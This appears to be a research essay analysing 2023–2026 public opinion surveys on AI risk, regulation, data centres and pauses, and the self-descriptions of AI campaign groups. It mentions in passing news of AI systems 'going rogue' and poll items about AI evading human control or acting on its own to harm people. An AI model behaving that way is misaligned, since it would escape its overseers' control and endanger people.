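More conservative participants worried slightly less about two of the 16 worries, inequality (a correlation of -0.22) and bias and discrimination (-0.16). Politics made no notable difference to the other 14. People seem to have a general level of worry about AI and to adjust it when an AI problem resembles a political issue on which they already take a side.

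Participants might have given similar answers because they didn't understand what they were rating. The study allows a partial check, because half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, while the other half also read a longer explanation with examples. Average concern differed by only 0.14 points between the two groups, which could easily be chance. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had stable views, or may have been so worried that more detail added little.

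### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

If worries about AI rise and fall together, the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms looks doubtful. Ethics researchers made this complaint, and so did a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how societies assess risk, quotes the editorial as urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Häggström pointed out that only evidence can settle whether such talk is a distraction.

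The best evidence so far comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

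Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ between groups. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

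The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. If they distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
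| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | -0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these effects were statistically clear after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing: both figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe and, in the first study, of everyday harm too, a pattern that a general worry about AI would produce.

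The exception came in the second study, where people who had read about existential threats expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact (-0.42), a result that narrowly missed significance after correction. Critics of extinction talk would predict this effect, but it disappeared in the third study, which was larger and used the same question. The researchers call their findings on this measure mixed and conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

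They also found that participants could tell the two kinds of risk apart. In a factor analysis, existential and immediate risks fell under different factors, whereas Clearer Thinking found a single dominant one. These results are compatible, because people could see the two kinds of risk as distinct while those who worry more about one also tend to worry more about the other. Similarly, mathematical and language ability differ, but people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

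Participants rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and thought existential harm was less likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is surprising because the end of humanity would presumably be worse than widespread fake news. The ten-point scale may have been too limited to show the difference.

A bigger problem is that participants can rate every risk nine out of ten, whereas newspapers, research funders and parliaments have to leave some risks out. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible. Reading five headlines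 once is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

Some commentators have claimed more than the evidence supports. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

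### Feared but distant

When people do separate the risks of AI, they seem to sort them by how near and how likely they are. *UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion, a research group that studies public attitudes, covers a December 2025 survey about 14 risks with an effective sample of 2,774 British adults. Deepfakes ranked highest, with 51% of people extremely concerned. A third or more were extremely concerned about each of privacy, children's safety and nuclear risk.

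Diffusion compared how worried people were about each outcome with how likely they thought it was. Loss of privacy, the replacement of low-paid jobs and the manipulation of financial markets scored high on both. Bioweapons, AI control of nuclear weapons and threats to children's safety worried people but seemed less likely to them. The replacement of highly paid jobs scored low on both.

The British public groups threats to children's safety with bioweapons, although most specialists would class them as everyday harms. This is a reasonable way to sort dangers, but it differs from the division between AI safety and AI ethics. It does resemble the disagreement over likelihood that Bristow and colleagues found beneath that division. Experts who disagree about likelihood have formed rival camps, but a member of the public can worry about both kinds of risk and expect one sooner than the other.

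Diffusion's *California AI Compass*, based on a survey of 1,400 Californians in April and May 2025, found a similar pattern. Respondents considered fake images, loss of privacy and disinformation both very likely and very worrying. Deepfakes concerned 64% and disinformation 59%, according to Futurism, a technology news site. Autonomous weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons also worried respondents, but as risks that "feel more distant".

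When participants in the California focus groups spoke of privacy, they mostly meant that somebody would use their data against them, by refusing them a job, charging them more or denying them a service. An ethics researcher would call much of this algorithmic discrimination, so a poll that listed privacy and discrimination as separate risks would probably undercount concern about discrimination.

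In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take AI's risks more seriously, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, according to the forum post *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*. Safety researchers often name engineered pandemics as one of the worst things AI could help somebody cause. Both expectations could be right, but many people evidently don't think of pandemics primarily as an AI danger.

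### Looking for the two camps in the public

There are three studies that group people by their attitudes to AI, and none describes a group that cares about catastrophe but dismisses everyday harm, or the reverse. Studies of this kind might find such groups if the public were divided into a safety camp and an ethics camp.

In California, Diffusion found five groups:

- Market Optimists (14%)
- Hopeful Regulators (23%)
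- Pragmatic Skeptics (14%)
- Alarmed Populists (19%)
- the Cautiously Disengaged (30%)

The groups differ mostly in their excitement, trust and views on government. Market Optimists and Hopeful Regulators are almost equally excited about AI (72% and 68%), but 70% of Hopeful Regulators favour strong laws, compared with 48% of Market Optimists. Pragmatic Skeptics resemble an ethics camp in their worries about jobs, inequality and privacy, but Diffusion doesn't report that they dismiss larger dangers.

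Diffusion sorted people into the British report's six groups by how concerned and how excited they are, who they expect to win and lose, and whether they think change is too fast. These criteria don't distinguish concern about catastrophic risks from concern about everyday ones, so the absence of two such camps in the report is weak evidence that the British public isn't divided that way.

The Seismic Foundation's method was more open. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Seismic staff and co-authors (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), explains that respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements on each of 15 questions about AI and the world at large. Software combined questions whose answers tended to go together, then sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups. Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) identifies five of these groups as ready for civic action.

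One of the five groups, the World Guardians, worries about almost every AI risk. Its members are fairly affluent and socially progressive, and they worry about climate change more than most people do. Of these members, 57% are worried about AI making decisions in war, 54% about AI in politics and 49% about AI replacing human relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues say the group sees AI's existential risks as adding to those the world already faced.

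The Tech-Positive Urbanites use AI eagerly and are twice as likely as average to say it could soon do almost all of their job. In focus groups, they described this worry as part of a wider loss of control. The published quotations are about cheap labour and rich "tech bros" who see only dollar signs, so these people seem to have meant losing control to other people, not to machines as a safety researcher might assume.

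### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities found that 59% of US adults agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while 26% disagreed. One might expect those who disagreed to draw the sharpest line between catastrophic and everyday risks.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* surveyed a new sample of 1,101 Americans about the statement and asked them to explain their answers. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could fit more than one. The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems matter more. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. Fewer said people would keep AI under control (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%), or thought it incapable of such harm (5%), often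 because it has no feelings.

The most common objection was about how high a priority AI should be, and many who raised it accepted that AI could be dangerous. Only about 80 of the 1,101 participants both disagreed with the statement and explicitly denied that AI would cause extinction. The real number of sceptics must be higher, since the researchers did not count implied denials.

The statement probably encouraged comparisons, because it puts AI next to pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI is a serious danger but nuclear war is a worse one has good reason to disagree with it. Younger participants were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43.3% vs. 27.8%), often climate change.

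Several participants explicitly distinguished catastrophic risks from everyday ones. One did not consider AI a large threat at present, "though AI ethics is definitely undervalued". Another thought the risk of extinction was overblown and saw much more danger in governments using AI on their own people. A third did not believe AI would cause extinction but wanted careful monitoring to prevent other bad effects.

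Other answers misunderstand the technology, such as by claiming that AI can only do what somebody has programmed it to do, but these mistakes are unrelated to mixing up safety and ethics. Some of the reasoning is also out of date, particularly in answers that called AI harmless because it was still so limited in 2023. Rethink Priorities adds that people may not know the true reasons for their opinions, so overcoming a stated objection might not change anyone's mind. The sample was also not nationally representative.

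### How a majority can believe in a risk and still rank it last

Asking people whether a risk is real measures something different from asking them to rank risks, and the results can be far apart. For example, suppose 100 people rate four AI risks from 0 to 10, and a rating of 5 or more means they consider the risk real.

| Group | Deepfakes | Lost jobs | Privacy | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
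| 40 people | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 35 people | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 25 people | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Seventy-five of the 100 people consider loss of control a real risk, but all 100 rank it last among the four worries. A pollster who asks whether people agree that it is a risk could therefore report that three-quarters of the public fear losing control of AI, while one who asks for their biggest worry would find that nobody names it. The four worries also correlate positively, because the last group is less worried about all of them. The same public can have a general worry about AI, mostly believe in catastrophic risk, and still firmly prefer to tackle everyday harms.

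The ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps. The first group rates loss of control 6 and the last group rates it 1, but the two groups look identical in a ranking.

Real surveys show the same contrast. In Pulse, Americans agreed on average that AI poses significant danger, but 37% said they worried "only a little bit" about its effects on their lives and society, and 19% not at all. In Seismic's survey, people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Yet when asked about AI itself, 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing Seismic's survey among others, also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%.

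That figure matters because Seismic has become associated with the idea that extinction ranks last among people's concerns about AI. In the paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, extinction comes last in a separate test, in which 1,063 Americans compared campaign messages. The message least likely to make people sign a petition isn't necessarily about the risk they fear least.

People rank AI behind other threats when asked what might cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to name the three most likely causes. It concluded that AI was "not a wholly niche issue", but AI came well behind nuclear weapons and climate change. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war.

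AI may be catching up with other perceived causes of human extinction. When the Existential Risk Observatory repeated its open-ended question in 2026, 34% of Americans named AI among the three most likely causes, up from the 24% that Otto had reported. The group suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about systems going rogue caused the increase. Those who named AI did not necessarily consider it the most likely cause.

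Concern about AI in general may also be rising relative to other issues. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. Just over a third placed the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Seismic had found AI low on the list a year earlier, but it asked a different question in fewer and richer countries, so the two surveys cannot show how much opinion moved. Public First also asked about AI as a whole, so people who chose it could have been thinking of their jobs, their children or the end of the world.

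## Does worry about AI amount to opposition to AI?

Mostly not. American polls from 2026 find widespread unease about AI, but most people also use it, and many more of them want rules for it than want it stopped. Headlines and campaigners often run together five attitudes:

- unease about AI, or an expectation that it will do more harm than good
- refusing to use it
- opposing a data centre nearby
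- wanting the government to regulate it
- wanting its development paused or stopped

Someone can oppose a data centre or want a pause in AI development without rejecting AI itself, and can hold either view without the other. A farmer with no opinion of chatbots may fight a data centre over the water supply, and a safety researcher may want a pause because she expects great things from AI once people can control it.

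Pollsters rarely ask about outright rejection of AI, but the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) did. In its survey, 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. The rest on the first question includes both people who agreed and any who took no side, so outright rejection is at most about half and could be much lower. Meanwhile, 35.6% thought it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given what it might do for people.

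### How much unease there is depends on the question

Several pollsters asked for an overall verdict on AI this year, each with a different question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults in late June whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited or more concerned. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked another 5,119 adults in February to predict AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), part of the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,320 adults in June and July about AI's impact on the country over ten years.

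Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether 1,397 adults surveyed in March thought AI would do more good or harm in their day-to-day lives. According to The Washington Times (2026), NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters around the start of March for their opinion of AI itself.

| Poll | What people judged | Positive | Negative | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
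| Pew, June | Feelings about AI's growing use in daily life | 9% | 52% | 38% |
| Pew, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Annenberg, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| NBC News, February–March | AI itself, favourable or not | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Good or harm in day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | 11% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, but they are a majority in only two. Much of the variation comes from whether the poll had a middle answer. Pew and Annenberg let people answer that the good and bad were equal, and about a third did. Quinnipiac reported only good, harm and no opinion, which pushes people with mixed views to one side.

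Pew's June question is the easiest to misread, because it measures whether concern or excitement is stronger. A person who is "more concerned than excited" may still be excited. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found that 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both.

People also judge AI differently from one use to another. When Annenberg asked about medical research in February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact over the next decade and 16% a negative one. When it asked about personal privacy in the summer, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. Respondents asked for an overall verdict on AI have to combine these judgements, and pollsters can't see how each person does it.

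### Using AI is not approval, and not using it is not refusal

In Annenberg's summer survey, 79% of adults had used or interacted with AI in the past month. Pew's February figure was 49%, but Pew asked only about chatbots. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults conducted online in July, found that 72% had tried at least one major AI tool and 27% used one every day.

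These figures set an upper limit on how many people refuse to use AI, since someone who used it last month is not boycotting it. The number who refuse on principle is probably well below that limit, because many non-users have presumably never had a reason to try AI. Among Annenberg's non-users, 47% had heard little or nothing about AI, and 34% of people over 65 were non-users, compared with 15% of those under 30.

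But using AI is weak evidence of approving of it. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI. Among daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

Some people refuse AI for particular purposes and accept it for others. Between 45% and 54% of the Rutgers respondents said AI should have no part in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for medical treatment. When Quinnipiac asked people to imagine a tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% wanted to rely on both a human and AI, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

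In Annenberg's summer figures, about 53% of adults had used AI in the past month and also said the government had done too little to regulate it. Of all adults, 34% had used AI many times or almost every day, 45% had used it less often and 21% had not used it. The share who said the government had done too little was 63% among frequent users and 70% among occasional ones, so the combined share is 0.34 × 63% + 0.45 × 70%. The same calculation works for the other questions.

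| Share of all adults | Used AI in the past month | Did not use it |
|---|---|---|
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 53% | 15% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 47% | 13% |
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 28% | 11% |

About seven in ten people who expect AI to be bad for the country had used it within the past month, so a journalist who called the whole group "anti-AI" would be applying that label mostly to people who use AI.

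The term "opposition" fits better for the 11% of adults who had not used AI and expected it to do harm. This figure is only a rough estimate of how many adults are committed opponents, because it includes people who had never come across a chatbot and leaves out opponents whose employers require them to use one. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of his university's results that Americans "are not rejecting AI outright, but they are sending a warning".

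### Data centres and the water supply

The strongest negative result in the 2026 polls is opposition to data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI systems run. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 71% of Americans opposed building one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Later that month, Quinnipiac found 65% against and 24% in favour. Annenberg found 61% against and 14% in favour in the summer, but its question did not mention AI and allowed the answer "neither", which a quarter of people chose.

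Gallup asked about data centres with the same wording it uses for nuclear power stations, which 53% of people opposed having in their area. Opposition to data centres was considerably higher, but some of it is resistance that any large industrial site would meet.

In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the data centres' heavy use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution. About one in five were concerned about local quality of life, such as traffic or loss of land, and about as many mentioned costs, including higher utility bills. Gallup says concerns about AI itself made up most of the remaining reasons.

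Opponents in Quinnipiac's poll also pointed to electricity costs (72%), water (64%) and noise (41%), but the poll offered only those three reasons, so nobody could say that they objected to AI itself. Gallup's open-ended answers are better evidence on this point, although people who dislike AI may still prefer to argue about water because a planning committee will listen to that argument.

Two results from Annenberg make it less plausible that opposition to data centres is generally a stand-in for opposition to AI. Frequent AI users were almost as likely as non-users to oppose a data centre nearby (60% compared with 64%), whereas they should mind it much less if it mainly represented AI to them. And among 1,241 people interviewed in both February–March and June–July, opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 percentage points, but the share who expected AI to harm the country did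 not rise.

Some opposition to data centres goes beyond not wanting one nearby. About 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres in an Associated Press poll published in September, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A general limit would slow AI's spread whether or not its supporters intended that. They would in effect be opposing AI, though they might see themselves as opposing only its electricity costs.

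### Wanting rules

Support for more regulation is about as common as opposition to data centres. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 13% thought it was doing enough. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal regulation.

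People who want a technology regulated usually expect it to remain in use. Most drivers, for example, want speed limits but don't oppose cars. In Pew's February survey, however, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

The newest poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked adults what the government's priorities should be. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026). Human control is the central aim of AI safety, and protecting workers is a familiar concern of AI ethics. Around half of adults gave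 the same importance to promoting innovation, which an opponent of AI would be unlikely to want.

One participant, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. He also said that AI was "going to evolve" and that he could do nothing to control it, which sounds more like resignation than opposition.

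### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Pew's February survey found that 63% of people think AI is moving too fast, and the Associated Press poll found 64%. Slower development could mean anything from more careful testing to a complete halt, and people seem to prefer the milder options. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

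A few days earlier, the research firm Public First had asked 2,064 adults about extinction and a pause for the news organisation Politico. Common Dreams quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down that total. Only 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while 20% saw a significant risk and 26%, the largest group, saw a moderate one.

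In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI models, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. At least 15% of adults therefore saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but did not support a pause. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 58% of Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump voters. This 14-point gap is wider than the ten-point gap between them on the risk itself.

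The poll's timing may have affected its results. Public First did its interviews between 13 and 15 September, just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone and the company's chief executive had called for slower development. Landymore also reports that 26% of respondents considered such warnings from AI leaders a marketing stunt.

Support for a pause depends even more on the alternative, as three linked questions in the AI Policy Institute's June poll of likely voters showed (full wording in *AI Toplines*, 2026). The "ban" in the poll was effectively a pause, since it would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe.

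| Choice offered | Pause or ban | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Pause more advanced models, or continue (Politico) | 48% | 31% |
| Temporary ban, or no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban, or compulsory guardrails (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 66% |

The AI Policy Institute asked the same voters both questions, so at least 42% of them must have chosen the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. The institute says that support for the ban looks more like a refusal to leave AI unregulated than a demand for prohibition, which seems right. It found the same pattern with data centres. A local ban had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no rules for AI, and 38% when they came with safety requirements and help for displaced workers.

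However, the 66% who preferred guardrails to a ban did not necessarily reject the argument for a pause. The guardrails in the question included "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control". Many safety researchers want a pause because they think nobody yet knows how to guarantee either. A voter who believes this description expects the guardrails to allow both safety and progress, and so has little reason to choose the ban. The question would be a fairer test if its wording included the possibility that the guardrails might fail.

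Politico's pollsters offered no option between pausing and continuing, so the 48% who chose a pause probably include many people who would have been satisfied with strict rules. Calling them all supporters of the pause movement would be wrong, and calling them opponents of AI would be worse, because a pause until systems are safe implies that development will resume.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

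Even a well-worded question about AI leaves respondents to decide what it refers to. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos found Americans almost evenly divided on whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks (42% agreed and 41% disagreed). Pew, however, found five times as many people concerned as excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a study by the firm Second Raven, tried to find out why the results differed. On 30 October 2025 the firm put the Ipsos question to 500 adults matched to the census, then had an AI interviewer ask them what they had been thinking of when they answered.

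Most people were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT. Others pictured voice assistants, search engines, fitness trackers, medical devices, or something futuristic they had never used. Whether they considered their own lives or society mattered more than which technology they had in mind. Most judged AI by what it did for them, while 36% mentioned at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance.

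| What respondents considered | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Benefits do not |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| Effects on society too | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven overstates its findings when it concludes that the frame people used "entirely" determined their answers. People explained their answers afterward, so those who already disliked AI may have cited social harms to justify that dislike. The firm also never asked the Pew question, so it did not directly compare the two polls.

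The numbers do not fully explain the Ipsos result either. If about 65% of people had considered society, instead of 36%, agreement would have fallen to Ipsos's 42%, but disagreement would have been only about 29%, compared with the 41% that Ipsos found. Differences in the samples or in how each survey handled neutral answers may explain the rest.

Better samples do support the basic distinction. In a February Pew survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative impact on society and 16% a positive one. For the impact on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 30% of employed people were concerned about their own job. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but tells a pollster that AI is bad may be thinking about the labour market when they answer, rather than about ChatGPT.

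### Supporting a cause or a sensible-sounding rule

The AI Policy Institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority*, bases its title partly on three statements that more than four in five voters agreed with. One was that "There should be a guaranteed “off switch” for the most powerful AI systems". Only 6% disagreed, and it is hard to see why anyone would, except out of concern about who would control the switch or whether it would work.

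Voters were also asked whether they agreed that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful AI systems and that Congress should address it, and 84% did. They had to agree or disagree with both parts together, so the 84% may include voters who doubted the risk but saw no harm in Congress looking into it.

The third said that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they "can demonstrate they can control them". It won 82% agreement, but only 21% of the same voters chose the temporary ban over guardrails. The ban would apply to anything more powerful than current systems, whereas a voter may think that AI smarter than humans is a long way off. But both proposals would forbid building a system until somebody had shown it to be safe, and most voters who agreed with the statement did not choose the ban.

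Support was lower when the institute described a specific measure and gave the case against it. For instance, 59% supported government safety testing of AI models and 23% opposed it, after reading that critics feared government influence over private companies and slower development. The 59% figure is more informative than the 86% for an off switch because respondents had read reasons to oppose the testing.

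The institute deserves credit for publishing every question and including such objections, but the survey's context could have encouraged cautious answers. If the questions were asked in the published order, voters had read several times about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before they reached the statements about control. Many may have been thinking of foreign enemies. The same data could also have supported a report that most voters put national security first. Asked to choose a priority, 71% preferred keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% preferred giving developers freedom to innovate.

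Other campaigners get similar results from similar questions. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of 2,000 adults said companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them. What people told Civiqs suggests that many respondents took "safe" to mean that a chatbot gets its facts right.

Sponsorship does not seem to have inflated these numbers much. The Associated Press has no campaign to promote, and its poll found nearly as much support for keeping AI under human control. The sponsor has more influence through its choice of questions. The Associated Press asked about human control alongside jobs, the environment and economic growth, which showed that protecting workers mattered to just as many people.

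Support for a cause should also affect what people want politicians to work on. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, within two weeks of the AI Policy Institute's. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both.

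## How do campaigners and researchers describe themselves?

Most of the groups that campaign against dangerous AI say they don't oppose AI itself. Some name themselves after a demand, such as a pause, and others after the people they want to protect. The public may not understand these groups in the way they describe themselves.

### Six groups in their own words

PauseAI's *FAQ* and a proposal by Stop AI, a protest group founded in 2024, explain what the two groups want. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* covers both, along with ControlAI, which lobbies politicians. Transformer is an AI policy newsletter whose publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. The other three groups are Humans First, which organises local meetings about AI; the coalition behind this year's Pro-Human AI Declaration; and DAIR, the ethics institute that attacked the pause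 letter in 2023.

| Group | How it presents itself | What it asks for | Whom it keeps away from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Volunteers reducing the risks of AI | A halt to building more powerful general systems until they are provably safe and under democratic control | People hostile to AI in general, anyone violent, political parties |
| Stop AI | A non-violent civil resistance organisation | A permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | AI companies, and much of the AI safety movement |
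| ControlAI | A professional campaign aimed at politicians | Official recognition that AI could cause extinction | The main funder of AI safety work |
| Humans First | A nonpartisan grassroots movement | Careful regulation of AI | Large technology companies |
| Pro-human declaration | A "pro-human movement" | Humans in charge of AI, and companies accountable for its effects | Companies racing to replace people |
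| DAIR | A research institute | Disclosure of training data, and companies responsible for what their products do | Longtermists and people who promote fear of extinction |

PauseAI rejects the label "anti-AI". Its *Communication strategy* tells volunteers not to publish AI-generated images because, "even if we are not anti-AI", people could easily call them hypocrites. The group evidently expects part of its audience to think it opposes AI, since the charge would only make sense to someone who thought so. On its values page, PauseAI says that using AI is fine, that AI models already translate its website, and that it doesn't want "purity spirals about being against AI". It also claims that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, but cites no survey.

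The distinction matters a lot to PauseAI's members. In an unsigned reply to Transformer's guide, one wrote that the group was "anti-AGI", which was "COMPLETELY different" from being anti-AI. The guide now carries a correction, dated 28 November, explaining that the groups do not all oppose every form of AI. Yet the following spring, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* called PauseAI an "anti-AI activist group". PauseAI can't assume that casual news readers have picked up the difference when a specialist newsletter used the label even after publishing that correction.

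Stop AI is closer to opposition to AI, because it names no condition under which development could resume. It wants to prevent "human extinction, mass job loss, and many other problems". UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) contrasts Stop AI's civil disobedience with the traditional AI safety approach of working with companies and governments. According to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders started the group because PauseAI's leaders would not let them organise illegal protests. A Stop AI protester has since climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker, who chairs a trust connected to Anthropic, a murderer.

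Émile Torres, an ethics writer and leading critic of AI safety, is one of Stop AI's most prominent supporters. Torres groups safety people with accelerationists, yet Stop AI's first stated reason for existing is the risk of extinction. An outsider who could not place Torres in one camp would therefore be right.

Transformer describes ControlAI as the most professional of the campaign groups. It holds no demonstrations, and its most notable success was getting British MPs and peers to sign a statement on extinction risk. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI company run by Connor Leahy. Leahy and Gabe have criticised people who want progress towards AGI to stop but publicly ask only for what they consider feasible, to avoid seeming extreme. They base this on conversations with safety researchers, investors and politicians, but don't say how many. If this is common, some people in AI safety describe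 their views as milder than they are.

DAIR attacked the pause letter without defending the AI industry. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that researchers cited in the letter also rejected it but still wanted AI development to change dramatically.

### From a pause to "pro-human"

The Future of Life Institute has changed its language more than any other group. In 2023 it asked for a pause defined in technical terms, covering systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026), it announced advertising and organising in five American states under the name "Protect What's Human", to support laws protecting residents' "safety, privacy, jobs, and healthcare". Of these words, only "safety" is a term from the field of AI safety, and most readers probably understand it more broadly.

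The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) a month later. Its press release of 4 March, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), lists faith groups, conservative media figures, trade unions and progressive organisations among the declaration's backers. The declaration's preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, carers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions. It also lists dangers to national security, privacy, democracy, childhood, family and faith. Some of these are familiar concerns of AI safety or AI ethics, but a threat to faith is not a concern of either.

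Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. According to *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a summary by the news aggregator Ground News, the organisers deliberately left out industry figures such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Musk's signature on the pause letter had made headlines three years earlier.

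The label "pro-human" avoids the charge of being against technology, but hardly anyone would call themselves anti-human. In February, the institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harms. As with the guaranteed off switch, such broad agreement can't show how many people would join a movement.

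Smaller groups have made similar choices. Humans in Control, which calls itself a bipartisan grassroots movement, uses the slogan "Protecting people today, safeguarding humanity tomorrow". The first half would suit an ethics organisation and the second a safety organisation. The group means supporters to see both as one cause.

### Two camps that both say "safety"

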